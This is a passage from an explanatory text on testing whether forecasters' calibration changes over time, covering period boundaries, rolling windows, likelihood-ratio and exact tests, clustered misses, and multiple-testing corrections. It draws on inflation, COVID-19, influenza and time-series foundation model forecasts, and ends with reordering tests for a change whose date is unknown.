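Boundaries are easiest to interpret when they are based on outside events, such as a pandemic, a change in how a statistical agency defines a quantity, or an update to the forecaster's own model. The analyst needs to date the event without reference to the forecast errors. Many forecasts will have been issued before the event for target dates after it. These are best kept in a separate group because they test whether the forecaster allowed for such an event, while forecasts issued after the event test whether the forecaster adapted to it.

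Dividing a record at events often produces periods of very unequal size. Dividing by calendar year has the same problem if a record has 10 forecasts from 2022, 10 from 2023 and 40 from 2024. Boundaries based on equal counts would combine 2022 and 2023 and split 2024 in half, giving three periods of 20 forecasts with about equally precise coverage figures. But the boundary dates are arbitrary, and a boundary can split a batch of questions that the forecaster answered on the same afternoon.

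With rolling windows, the analyst doesn't have to choose particular boundaries between periods. The analyst computes coverage over the latest 20 forecasts, for example, then moves the window forward by one forecast and repeats. Software often automates this. *coverage* (2025), a function for the programming language R, returns average coverage and a table of hits and misses for each horizon, arranged by target date. It also returns rolling averages on request.

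Rolling windows smooth the record, which makes changes look more gradual than they were. If true coverage drops suddenly from 90% to 60%, coverage in a window of 20 forecasts will average 75% after ten more forecasts and 60% after twenty. Smoothing also hides short failures. Suppose a forecaster with 80% coverage misses five outcomes in a row. Coverage will average 60% in a window of 20 forecasts that includes all five misses, but 72% in a window of 50.

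Overlapping windows make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. A record of 100 forecasts contains 81 rolling windows of 20, but at most five separate ones. Neighbouring windows share 19 forecasts, so a plot that stays below 80% for a long stretch may reflect a single cluster of misses. Rolling windows are useful for displaying a record, but separate periods with boundaries fixed in advance are a better basis for a simple judgement about calibration.

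### Bias in inflation forecasts

Economists spent decades disagreeing about whether professional forecasts of inflation were biased, partly because they studied different years. Croushore examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US private-sector forecasters. Using forecasts from 1971 onward, he tested whether the errors in the median forecast of average inflation over the next four quarters averaged zero.

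In the full sample it very nearly was. Against the first published figures, the average error was −0.06 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.81. (The p-value is the probability of an average error at least this far from zero if the forecasts were unbiased.) Croushore then changed the sample in several ways:

- He kept the start in 1971 and moved the end date. The test found significant bias only in a few cases, when the sample ended in the early 1980s.
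- He kept the end in 2008 and moved the start date. The test now found bias in many more subsamples.
- He used rolling windows of five and ten years. The results varied considerably with the end date.

The first of these exercises explains much of the historical disagreement. In the early 1980s, economists were testing the theory that people's expectations are rational, and many concluded from the inflation forecasts that they were not. Croushore (1998), in *Evaluating inflation forecasts*, had already noted that those tests relied mostly on data from the volatile 1970s. Adding later years made the bias disappear from the full record. Hafer and Hein found bias in 1970–1974, but not in 1975–1979, in 1980–1984, or over 1970–1984 as a whole.

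The results also depended on the length of the window. When Croushore applied a test designed for rolling windows to the growth forecasts, five-year windows ending in the late 1990s and early 2000s showed evidence against the forecasts, but no ten-year window did. For inflation, the strongest five-year results came from windows ending in the mid-to-late 1980s, while the ten-year windows that showed a problem ended in the 1990s and early 2000s. A reader who looked only at the end dates of the ten-year windows could easily place the forecasters' errors a decade too late.

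Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, extended the inflation record to forecasts made in 2022, this time using the mean forecast. The average error was +0.025 points over the full record and −0.105 when he stopped at the end of 2018 to exclude the pandemic. Neither differs significantly from zero. But these averages, which cover 208 and 192 quarterly forecasts, imply that the 16 forecasts made from 2019 to 2022 were too low by about 1.6 points on average. Those large errors moved the overall average closer to zero. Even without them, tests on five- and ten-year windows rejected the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased throughout, which Croushore attributes to "offsetting biases in sub-samples."

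A bias found in one period of a record may not help correct forecasts in the next. Croushore simulated such corrections by adding the average error of the previous five or ten years to each new forecast. Across three ways of handling data revisions, this increased the typical error (the root-mean-squared error) by 6% to 13% with five-year windows and by 17% to 25% with ten-year windows. Correcting only when the rolling test detected bias, and then by only half the estimated amount, did better, but the largest improvement was 6% and none was statistically significant. The biases were apparently too brief, or too hard to estimate, for a forecaster to correct them reliably.

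### What to report for each period

For interval forecasts, the analyst should report the number of forecasts, distinct questions, hits, misses above the interval and misses below it in each period. Suppose a period contains 18 forecasts with 80% intervals, resulting in 12 hits, 5 misses above and 1 miss below. A calibrated forecaster would expect 14.4 hits and 1.8 misses on each side. These counts suggest that the forecasts were too low, though 18 forecasts are too few to be confident of this.

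The average signed error is useful when all questions have the same units. If some are in millimetres and others in dollars, the analyst can instead report the share of outcomes above their median forecasts, which should be about half. Reporting the typical width of the intervals also shows whether coverage improved only because the intervals became wider. For yes/no questions, the basic figures are the sum of the probabilities and the number of events that happened. The report for each period should also include a count of questions still open.

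### When the mix of questions changes

Coverage can change between periods because the questions changed. Suppose a forecaster's 80% intervals contain 90% of outcomes for economic statistics and 60% for new technologies, and neither rate changes:

| | Economic statistics | New technologies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 27 of 30 (90%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |
| Later period | 9 of 10 (90%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |

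Total coverage falls by 15 points although the forecaster is as good as before at each kind of question. The total can also fall while both categories improve. If the later period had 10 hits in 10 for economic statistics and 20 in 30 for technologies, the total would be only 75%.

The simplest remedy is to compare coverage within each category. An analyst who needs a single figure can give the categories the same weights in both periods. With equal weights, coverage in the table is (90% + 60%)/2 = 75% in each period, so the false decline disappears. The drawback is that small categories gain influence. In the earlier period, each technology forecast moves the result by 5 points instead of 2.5. Reweighting also cannot help if a category is missing from one of the periods.

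Horizon needs the same treatment as subject matter. If an analyst sorts forecasts by issue date, an old period includes forecasts at all horizons, while a recent one includes only short-horizon forecasts because the longer ones have not yet resolved. The forecasters may also change from one period to the next. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, an analysis of predictions on two public platforms, finds that overconfidence is very common among newer or less dedicated predictors. A platform that attracted many newcomers in one year could therefore look worse calibrated that year even if no individual's judgment had changed.

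### Repeated forecasts on one question

Forecasters often update their answers, but all the updates on one question are scored against the same outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval for one question every month for a year, and the outcome falls outside all 12. The forecaster also gives one 80% interval for each of eight other questions, and seven of these contain the outcome. Counting every forecast gives 7 hits in 20, or 35%. Counting each question once gives 7 in 9, or 78%, which is very close to the nominal 80%.

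The remedy is to use one forecast per question in each period, chosen by a fixed rule such as "the forecast in force six months before the target date." Taking the last forecast before resolution is a poor rule because the outcome may be almost known by then. Alternatively, the analyst can average hits and misses within each question before averaging across questions.

Forecasts can also share part of an outcome. The inflation forecasts that Croushore studied were issued every quarter and each covered four quarters, so two consecutive forecasts have three quarters in common. A five-year window contains 20 forecasts, but only five that do not overlap. Croushore kept all the forecasts and adjusted the standard errors for the correlation caused by the overlap, which uses more of the data than keeping every fourth forecast.

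Predictions in prose create a similar difficulty because graders must decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The 2009 grading counted these as two predictions. One volunteer, commenting on Armstrong's results, marked the first false and the second true, although the second seems to add little to the first. Another commenter imagined someone making 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and almost all of them would be right or wrong together. Removing duplicates does not make the remaining questions independent, which limits how much evidence a short period can provide.

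### Questions that resolve early

Questions about when something will happen are particularly misleading in recent periods because they resolve when the event happens. Soon after the issue date, the only resolved questions are those whose events came quickly. An analyst who looks only at these will conclude that the forecaster expected events to happen too late, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

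For example, suppose a forecaster answers 20 questions in January 2020 about when various products will reach the market, and 20 similar questions in January 2025. Each time, the forecaster gives every product a 20% chance of arriving in each of the next five years. Suppose also that the forecasts are calibrated, so four products from each set arrive in each of its five years, spread evenly through the year.

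At the start of 2026, all 20 questions from 2020 have resolved, and the average difference between the arrival dates and the median forecasts is zero. Only four of the questions from 2025 have resolved. The median forecast for each was the middle of 2027, but the products arrived two years earlier on average, and all four PIT values are below 0.2. Comparing the two sets suggests that the forecaster has become far too pessimistic, even though the forecaster's calibration has not changed.

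The remedy is to include the open questions and compare the number of events so far with the sum of the probabilities the forecaster gave for each event happening by today. For the questions from 2025, that sum is 20 × 0.2 = 4, which matches the four events that happened. If nine had happened instead, that would have been real evidence that events were coming faster than the forecaster expected. The probabilities must come from the original forecasts, because later updates may already reflect the events.

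Many forecasters publish only a few quantiles, which give only a range for the sum of the probabilities that each event would have happened by today. Suppose that, out of ten questions, today's date falls between the median and the 75th percentile of the forecast for two, between the 25th percentile and the median for four, and before the 25th percentile for four. The sum is then at least 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 + 4 × 0 = 2 and at most 2 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 4.5, so it would be unremarkable if three of the events had happened.

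Yes/no questions with a deadline have the same bias. Suppose that in January 2021 a forecaster gives each of 50 events a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2025. If four have happened by the end of 2021, the resolved questions show four "yes" outcomes out of four, because a question can't resolve "no" before its deadline unless the event becomes impossible. The forecaster never gave a probability for the end of 2021, so the analyst would have to assume one. If the chance is the same in each year for events that have not yet happened, it is about 7% in the first year, or 3.4 expected events out of 50. Four events is consistent with that, but the assumption may be wrong. The analyst can avoid it by comparing only questions whose deadlines have passed, but must then wait until the end of 2025 for a result.

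## Testing periods that were fixed in advance

Coverage differs between periods in almost every record, if only by chance. Once an analyst has fixed the boundaries and counted the hits in each period, a significance test shows how often chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed. The tests below require the analyst to have chosen the boundaries without using the errors. Most also assume that outcomes are independent, which is often untrue of real forecasts.

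### Three hypotheses about coverage

An analyst who tests intervals with nominal level q may have any of three hypotheses in mind:

- **Pooled:** average coverage over the whole record is q.
- **Homogeneity:** coverage is the same in every period, whatever its value.
- **Joint:** coverage is q in every period.

The joint hypothesis holds exactly when the other two both hold. A forecaster whose 80% intervals have 65% coverage in every period satisfies homogeneity but not the pooled hypothesis. If coverage is instead 60% in half of the record and 100% in the other half, it averages 80%, so the pooled hypothesis holds but homogeneity does not.

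A likelihood-ratio test can measure the evidence against each hypothesis. It compares the probability of the observed hits and misses under the hypothesis with their probability under a less restrictive alternative, which uses the hit rates that best fit the data. The statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first. It is zero when the hypothesis fits as well as the alternative and grows as the hypothesis fits worse.

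Let period k contain h_k hits and m_k misses, with coverage c_k. Let H and M be the total hits and misses, and C the pooled coverage. The three statistics are:

Pooled = 2 [H ln(C/q) + M ln((1 − C)/(1 − q))]

Homogeneity = 2 Σ [h_k ln(c_k/C) + m_k ln((1 − c_k)/(1 − C))]

Joint = 2 Σ [h_k ln(c_k/q) + m_k ln((1 − c_k)/(1 − q))]

A term whose count is zero contributes nothing. The joint statistic is exactly the sum of the other two because ln(c_k/q) = ln(c_k/C) + ln(C/q), the same holds for the misses, and the hits and misses in the periods add up to H and M.

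In the earlier example of 40 forecasts with a nominal level of 80%, 12 of the first 20 and all of the last 20 were hits. Pooled coverage is exactly 80%, so the pooled statistic is zero. The first half contributes 2 [12 ln(0.6/0.8) + 8 ln(0.4/0.2)] = 4.2 to the homogeneity statistic and the second half contributes 2 × 20 ln(1/0.8) = 8.9, for a total of 13.1. The table compares this record with three others of the same length.

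| Hits in each half of 20 | Pooled | Homogeneity | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 and 13 | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 10 and 18 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 10.4 |
| 12 and 20 | 0 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

In large samples, each statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution if its hypothesis is true. With K periods, the pooled statistic has 1 degree of freedom, the homogeneity statistic K − 1 and the joint statistic K. For two periods, the 5% thresholds are 3.84 for the pooled and homogeneity statistics and 5.99 for the joint one.

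The parts are worth checking as well as the total. The forecaster with 13 hits in each half fails the pooled test, since 4.9 exceeds 3.84, but passes the joint test, since 4.9 is below 5.99. The joint test has a higher threshold because it also allows for differences between the periods, and this forecaster's periods don't differ.

### Exact tests for small counts

The chi-squared approximation can be poor when counts are small. It gives a p-value of 0.0003 for a homogeneity statistic of 13.1, while Fisher's exact test, which requires no approximation, gives 0.003 on the same data.

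Fisher's test fixes the total number of misses and calculates how likely each split between the periods would be if every forecast had the same chance of missing. Under that assumption, the 76,904,685 ways to choose which 8 of 40 forecasts miss are equally likely. All eight misses fall in the first half in 125,970 of them, a probability of 0.0016. Counting the equally extreme case in which they all fall in the second half doubles this to 0.0033. The calculation doesn't use the nominal level, so it tests only whether coverage changed.

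A binomial calculation tests whether each period's coverage differs from 80%. If the true rate is 80%, the probability of 12 or fewer hits in 20 is 0.032, and the probability of 20 hits in 20 is 0.012. Neither result is especially striking alone, but comparing them gives much stronger evidence because the two halves depart from 80% in opposite directions.

The approximation is sometimes accurate. For the joint hypothesis it gives a p-value of 0.0014, and adding up the exact probabilities of every pair of hit counts with a statistic of at least 13.1 gives 0.0015. But an analyst would have to do the exact calculation to know that the approximation was close, and that calculation takes a computer almost no time for records of this size.

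In *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, Wallis recast the likelihood-ratio tests as the more familiar Pearson chi-squared tests and included exact p-values. The Pearson statistic sums the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. In the example, homogeneity implies 16 hits and 4 misses in each half, so the statistic is 1 + 4 + 1 + 4 = 10. Its approximate p-value is 0.0016, which is closer than the likelihood-ratio result but still half the exact value.

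A drawback of exact tests is that they can produce only a few different p-values when there are few misses. With eight misses and halves of equal length, a 7–1 split has a two-sided p-value of 0.044, and a 6–2 split is not significant at the 5% level. If only four of the 40 forecasts miss, the number expected from calibrated 90% intervals, even a 4–0 split has a p-value of 0.11, so Fisher's test cannot reject homogeneity at that level however the misses are distributed.

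With more than two periods, the analyst can shuffle the hits and misses among the periods thousands of times and recompute the homogeneity statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real record. Shuffling keeps the total number of misses fixed, as Fisher's test does.

### Christoffersen's tests for clustered misses

The best-known tests of interval forecasts use the same decomposition but group the forecasts differently. Christoffersen effectively grouped them by whether the previous forecast was a hit or a miss, rather than by date. If misses tend to follow misses, the forecaster's intervals are too narrow at identifiable times, even if total coverage is correct.

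Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, describe the principle that forecast errors should be unpredictable from information available when the forecast was made. For one-step-ahead intervals, hits should therefore be independent of one another and have a constant probability equal to the nominal level. The corresponding condition for PIT values is that they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

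The test of independence requires counts of four transitions: hit to hit, hit to miss, miss to hit, and miss to miss. Financial Risk Forecasting's *Testing the independence of violations* gives the formulas. The estimated probability of a miss after a hit is the number of hits followed by a miss divided by the number of hits followed by either outcome. The probability of a miss after a miss is estimated the same way. The independence statistic compares a model in which these two probabilities may differ with one in which they are equal.

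Adding the independence statistic to the statistic for pooled coverage gives a joint test, which Christoffersen called a test of conditional coverage. The sum is exact if the analyst leaves out the first forecast, which has no predecessor. *CHRISTOF* (Weron, 2007) provides a MATLAB function that computes all three statistics.

Christoffersen's test and the comparison of periods can give opposite results. The table shows two ways to arrange the eight misses within the first 20 of the 40 forecasts. The misses are forecasts 2, 3, 6, 9, 10, 13, 16 and 19 in the scattered arrangement, and forecasts 5 to 12 in the consecutive one.

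| Arrangement | Misses after a hit | Misses after a miss | Independence statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 6 of 31 (19%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0.1 |
| Eight in a row | 1 of 31 (3%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 24.7 |

Both arrangements have a homogeneity statistic of 13.1, since each half has the same counts in both. But the independence test detects no dependence in the scattered case, because it compares each forecast only with the one before it, and a miss rate of 40% leaves many hits between the misses. That test is better suited to short bursts of misses, such as a bank might have in a turbulent week, while comparing periods is better for a moderate change that lasts.

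The independence test also needs care when forecasts overlap. Askanazi and colleagues note that even optimal forecasts made h steps ahead can have errors that are correlated up to h − 1 steps apart. A single shock can therefore cause three or four consecutive misses in forecasts of inflation over the next four quarters. Testing only forecasts that do not overlap avoids this problem.

### High misses, low misses and PIT values

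Coverage alone cannot reveal a reversal of bias like the one in DIRECTION. Suppose two periods each have 16 hits in 20, but all four misses are above the interval in the first period and below it in the second. The homogeneity statistic for coverage is then zero.

The analyst can also test which side the misses fall on by using three categories, below, inside and above, with nominal shares of 10%, 80% and 10%. The likelihood-ratio statistic splits into pooled and homogeneity parts as before, with twice as many degrees of freedom. In this example the pooled part is zero and the homogeneity part is 11.1, with an approximate p-value of 0.004. A simple exact test uses only the eight misses. There are 70 ways to choose which four are high, and in two of them all the high misses fall in one period and all the low misses in the other, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. This is larger than the approximate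 p-value partly because the exact test does not use the way the total number of misses divides between the periods.

The side on which outcomes fall matters in practice. Wallis applied these methods to the Bank of England's fan charts, which show a range of likely inflation that widens further into the future. The ranges widened too quickly, and events did not justify the Bank's "excessive concern" with the risk of high inflation.

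When full distributions are available, comparing PIT values is usually more sensitive. The analyst can look for a change in bias by comparing the average PIT value in each period. A calibrated forecaster's PIT values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289, so with 20 forecasts in each of two periods, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.091. In the construction DIRECTION, the averages are 2/3 and 1/3, a difference of 3.7 standard errors.

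This comparison would miss the miscalibration in WIDTH, where the average PIT value is 0.5 in both periods. The analyst should instead compare the average distance of the PIT values from 0.5, which is 0.25 for a calibrated forecaster. That distance is 0.19 when the intervals are too wide and 0.31 when they are too narrow, a difference of 2.7 standard errors.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is more general and measures the largest gap between the cumulative shares of PIT values in the two periods. With 20 forecasts in each period, the gap must be at least 45 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. The expected curves are at most 50 points apart in DIRECTION but at most 19 points apart in WIDTH. The test therefore has a reasonable chance of detecting a reversal of bias, but it would usually miss a change in width that the more specific comparison could detect.

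### Yes/no forecasts

For yes/no questions, the natural statistic is the number of events that happened minus the sum of the stated probabilities, divided by the standard deviation of that difference:

z = (events − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p)).

The denominator assumes that the events are independent. If the probabilities are right and there are enough questions, z is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

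Suppose a forecaster's probabilities add up to 12 in one year and 15 in the next, and the number of events has a standard deviation of 2.5 in each year. If 18 events happen in the first year and 9 in the second, the total of 27 matches the forecasts. But the number of events is 2.4 standard deviations above the forecast in the first year and 2.4 below it in the second. You can test whether the error changed by dividing the difference between the two errors, 6 − (−6) = 12, by its standard deviation, √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5. The result is 3.4, which would be very unlikely if the forecaster were calibrated in both years.

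When there are few questions, simulation is safer than the normal approximation. The analyst can draw each event's outcome from its stated probability, record the difference between the two years' errors, and repeat this many times.

The statistic can still miss overconfidence within a period. In the earlier example, where seven of ten events given a 90% chance happened, as did three of ten given a 10% chance, z is zero. One solution is to multiply each difference between outcome and probability by 1 − 2p before adding them up, and to adjust the denominator to match. This reverses the sign of the errors for probabilities above 50%, so overconfidence at high and low probabilities adds up instead of cancelling out. In the example, the weighted statistic is 3.0.

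### Bias and correlated errors

To test for changes in bias, the analyst can regress the forecast errors on a set of period indicators:

e_t = b_1 D_1t + … + b_K D_Kt + u_t.

Here e_t is the error of forecast t, D_kt is 1 if the forecast belongs to period k and 0 otherwise, and u_t is what remains. Each estimated coefficient is the average error in its period. The regression lets the analyst test whether the coefficients are all equal, or all zero, while adjusting for correlation between errors.

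That adjustment can change the result of the test. Suppose the average errors are +6 and −6 in two periods of 20 forecasts each, and the errors have a standard deviation of 8 within each period. The ordinary standard error of each average is 1.8, so each bias is 3.4 standard errors from zero. But suppose also that the forecasts are quarterly and each covers four quarters, so that every error is the sum of four independent shocks of equal size. The correct standard error is then about 3.5, and each bias is only 1.7 standard errors from zero.

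Standard errors that are robust to serial correlation use the data to estimate the correlation between nearby forecast errors. They improve on ordinary standard errors but tend to be too small in short records. A period of 20 overlapping forecasts provides little information about how strongly the errors are correlated, so a result near the 5% threshold deserves some scepticism even after the adjustment.

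### Correcting for several periods

An analyst who tests many periods will probably find a significant result by chance, even if the forecaster is calibrated throughout. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 23% with five independent periods and 40% with ten.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five periods and a threshold of 0.05, a period counts as miscalibrated only if its p-value is below 0.01. Holm's method also keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5% but rejects somewhat more often. It compares the smallest of K p-values with 0.05/K, the next smallest with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

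In the 40-forecast example, doubling the binomial probabilities to allow for errors in either direction gives 0.023 for the second half and 0.064 for the first. Holm's method compares 0.023 with 0.025 and then 0.064 with 0.05, so it narrowly detects miscalibration in the second half but does not detect it in the first. The evidence that the later intervals were too wide is stronger than the evidence that the earlier ones were too narrow, even though coverage of 60% looks worse than coverage of 100%.

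The homogeneity test avoids much of this problem because it covers all the periods at once. It is sensible to run it first and then use the corrected tests to identify which periods are responsible. The correction should count every test the analyst ran, including those for bias, high and low misses, and other nominal levels, not just those in the final report.

### COVID-19 forecasts by phase of the epidemic

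The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from many research teams and combined them into an ensemble by taking the median of the teams' submitted values at each quantile. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly reported cases, made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. They used the estimated reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, to classify every forecast week in each state as increasing, peak, decreasing or nadir.

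Calibration varied greatly over time. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes across states and territories, even one week ahead. Coverage also fell below 50% in the growth phases of the Delta and Omicron waves. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted its last ensemble forecasts in December 2021, cases in most locations fell outside the 95% intervals at every horizon. Nearly all teams had their highest coverage when cases were at a low point.

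Teams also generally predicted too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling, so a pooled average would have understated the bias in both phases. A pooled check would still have shown that most teams' intervals, including the ensemble's 50% and 80% intervals, were too narrow, because their coverage was well below the nominal level over the whole record. It would not have shown that coverage was worst when the public most needed the forecasts.

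Classifying weeks by phase can bias a test of calibration, because a week's reproduction number depends on that week's cases. Weeks with unexpectedly many cases are more likely to count as increasing, so even a calibrated forecaster would tend to appear to forecast too low in that phase. The bias is limited, because a calibrated forecaster's 95% intervals miss only 5% of outcomes. Even if every miss fell in the growth phases, coverage there could be below 50% only if those phases made up less than a tenth of the record. Results by calendar month do not have this bias.

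Treating the forecasts as independent would also greatly exaggerate the evidence. The state-level analysis included 280,132 forecasts, but neighbouring states had similar outbreaks and the record contained only a few major waves. Lopez and colleagues formally compared the phases using a regression method designed for correlated observations. The test used a score that combines calibration with sharpness, so it did not assess coverage alone. Most teams scored worse in the increasing and decreasing phases than in the other two.

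The ensemble LNQ-ens1 had close to nominal coverage in every phase. But it stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so part of its advantage may come from not having forecast the later periods.

Influenza forecasts allow a cleaner comparison because seasons are fixed in advance. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports the coverage of a similar ensemble's 95% intervals for hospitalizations. One week ahead, coverage was 89.6% in the first season and 85.7% in the second. Four weeks ahead, it was 83.7% and 77.9%. The intervals were therefore too narrow at both horizons in both seasons, and somewhat more so in the second. Coverage again declined when hospitalizations were changing rapidly.

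### Cancellation in time-series foundation models

Time-series foundation models are AI systems trained on large collections of data so that they can forecast new series without further training. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) evaluated 14 of them on 55 dataset configurations from areas such as energy, traffic and health. It tested whether miscalibration cancelled out between forecast horizons and between high and low predicted values, and the same approach can be applied to periods.

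For each of nine quantiles, the researchers compared the share of outcomes below the quantile with the share the model implied. To calculate the pooled error, they averaged the errors over horizons before dropping the sign, so positive and negative errors could cancel. For the horizon-wise error, they dropped the sign before averaging, which prevented cancellation. If the error is +10 percentage points at one horizon and −10 at another, the pooled error is 0 and the horizon-wise error is 10. The researchers call the difference the "horizon gap", and it measures the amount of cancellation. A similar "conditioning gap" measures cancellation between forecasts with different predicted values.

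Both gaps are positive even when there is no real cancellation, because coverage always fluctuates by chance. The researchers therefore estimated how large each gap would be by chance alone:

- For the horizon gap, they repeatedly drew whole series at random with replacement and shifted the results so that every horizon had the same coverage. Drawing whole series preserved the correlation between forecasts of the same series.
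- For the conditioning gap, they shuffled the records of hits and misses among series while leaving the predictions in place. This removed any connection between the predicted value and coverage.

At the 5% level, the horizon gap was significant in 82% of 686 model–dataset pairs and the conditioning gap in 65%. If there were no real structure, each would be significant in about 5% of pairs. The pairs are not independent, since all 14 models forecast the same datasets, but this can hardly explain percentages so far above 5%.

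In the most striking example, the model Moirai-Small forecast hourly traffic speeds in Seattle with a pooled error of only 0.8 percentage points but a horizon-wise error of 9.8 points. Its coverage rose and fell with the time of day, and errors of up to 38 points cancelled out over each 48-hour forecast. Another model, Chronos-T5-Small, had small average errors on five-minute traffic speeds, but when it predicted congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90th-percentile forecast instead of 10%.

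A correction that treats all forecasts alike cannot remove such errors. Raising a quantile at every horizon reduces the error where the quantile was too low but increases it where the quantile was already too high. The researchers prove that no correction of this kind can bring the horizon-wise error below half the original horizon gap. In their experiments, a standard correction fitted to the earliest fifth of the forecasts reduced the pooled error by 37% but the horizon-wise error by only 19%. On the Seattle traffic data, it made the horizon-wise error slightly worse. For the same reason, if a forecaster was too low in one period and too high in another, a single adjustment to the whole record cannot correct both.

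The tests have little power on small datasets. With fewer than 50 forecast windows, the conditioning gap was significant in 37% of pairs, compared with 79% when there were at least 1,000. Chance accounted for about two-thirds of the average gap in the small datasets. Correlation between errors at different horizons also reduces power. In simulations with value-dependent miscalibration, the test detected it every time when the errors were independent, but only 48% of the time when errors at neighbouring horizons had a correlation of 0.9.

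These tests also need at least two series, so the researchers had to exclude datasets with only one. A single forecaster's record is more like those excluded datasets. An analyst can resample batches of related questions instead of whole series, but this works only if the record contains enough roughly independent batches.

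## Finding a change whose date is unknown

Often no outside event suggests where to divide a record. The analyst plots the errors, notices a bad stretch and wants to know whether it is more than chance. Tests for periods fixed in advance overstate the evidence in this case, because they do not account for the analyst having chosen the boundary after looking at the errors.

### False alarms from a searched boundary

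Suppose a forecaster issues 40 intervals with a nominal level of 80%, and the misses are forecasts 3, 6, 9, 12, 14, 17, 20 and 33. A boundary after forecast 20 puts seven misses in the first half and one in the second. If the analyst had chosen that boundary in advance, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.044.

But suppose the analyst tried every boundary that leaves at least ten forecasts on each side and kept the one with the strongest contrast. There are 21 such boundaries, and the homogeneity statistic is largest, at 6.2, after forecast 20. The relevant question is now how often a random order of 32 hits and 8 misses would produce a statistic of at least 6.2 at any of the 21 boundaries. Counting the possible orders gives 13.1%. The search has therefore tripled the chance of a false alarm. (It does not multiply the chance by 21, because neighbouring boundaries divide the record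 in almost the same way.)

Economists face a similar problem when they fit a forecasting model to the early part of a data set and evaluate its forecasts on the rest, because they have to choose the date that separates the two. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated what happens when a researcher tries many dates and reports the most favourable result. They compared a simple benchmark with a model that added one useless predictor. When the researcher tried splits from 10% to 90% of the way through the data, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% gave a significant improvement for at least one split in 15% of cases. With five useless predictors, this rose to nearly 22%.

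False alarms were most common when the split came late and left a short evaluation period. Even searching only for splits between 80% and 90% of the way through the data raised the false alarm rate above 10%. Real improvements were also hardest to detect with a late split and easiest with an early one.

The choice of split also matters in real data. Hansen and Timmermann tested whether a measure of credit risk helped predict monthly US stock returns between 1926 and 2010. Their test statistic, which is positive when the predictor helps, ranged from −6.77 to 2.01 depending on when the evaluation began.

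A researcher who tries only one split may still be influenced by the data in choosing it. Hansen and Timmermann point out that other researchers may already have examined many splits of the same data, and their results can affect which one looks natural. Similarly, if commentators have already noticed a run of errors in a well-known forecasting record, an analyst who places a boundary at that date has not fixed it in advance.

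To correct for searching over sample splits, Hansen and Timmermann treat the smallest p-value as a test statistic and work out its distribution under that search. With one extra predictor and splits from 10% to 90% of the sample, the smallest p-value must fall below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level. That threshold is specific to their test, but the same approach works for calibration.

### The reordering test

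For a record of hits and misses, the analyst can account for the search by repeating it on shuffled data:

1. Decide which boundaries are admissible, for example all those with at least ten forecasts on each side.
2. Compute the homogeneity statistic at every admissible boundary and keep the largest value.
3. Put the hits and misses in random order, search all the boundaries again, and keep the largest value from the shuffled record.
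4. Repeat the third step several thousand times. The p-value is the share of records, counting the real one, whose largest value is at least as high as that of the real record.

If the forecaster's hit rate never changed and the outcomes are independent, every order of the hits and misses is equally likely. Running the search on shuffled records therefore shows how large a contrast it tends to find by chance.

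The earlier example, with eight misses scattered over the first 20 forecasts and none in the last 20, shows a significant change under this stricter test. The largest statistic is 14.2, at a boundary after forecast 19, and only 0.24% of all possible orders produce a value that high. The boundary is a rough estimate of when the change happened, since moving it to after forecast 22 lowers the statistic only to 11.2.

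The same procedure works with the comparisons of average PIT values and of their average distances from 0.5. An analyst who tries both should repeat both searches in every shuffle and keep the more extreme result, because choosing between the two statistics is part of the search.

Shuffling outcomes between questions doesn't work for yes/no forecasts, because an event given a 90% probability should happen more often than one given 10%. The analyst can instead simulate each outcome from its stated probability and search the simulated records for a change.

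A test with a single boundary works poorly for a period of miscalibration in the middle of a record, because the well-calibrated forecasts on either side dilute the contrast. The analyst can instead search over pairs of boundaries, comparing the forecasts between them with all the others. This search involves many more comparisons, so a contrast of a given size is less convincing.

### Reordering in blocks

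Shuffling individual forecasts is misleading when neighbouring outcomes depend on each other. Suppose one recession caused all eight misses, which are forecasts 5 to 12. The largest homogeneity statistic is 24.8, and only about one in 78,000 orderings produces a value that high. But this calculation wrongly treats the eight misses as independent events.

The remedy is to shuffle blocks of consecutive forecasts, which keeps most of the dependence intact. If the analyst cuts the record into five blocks of eight, two blocks contain four misses each and the other three contain none. The blocks can be arranged in 20 distinguishable orders, and two of them give a statistic as large as the real one. The p-value is therefore 0.10 instead of 0.00001.

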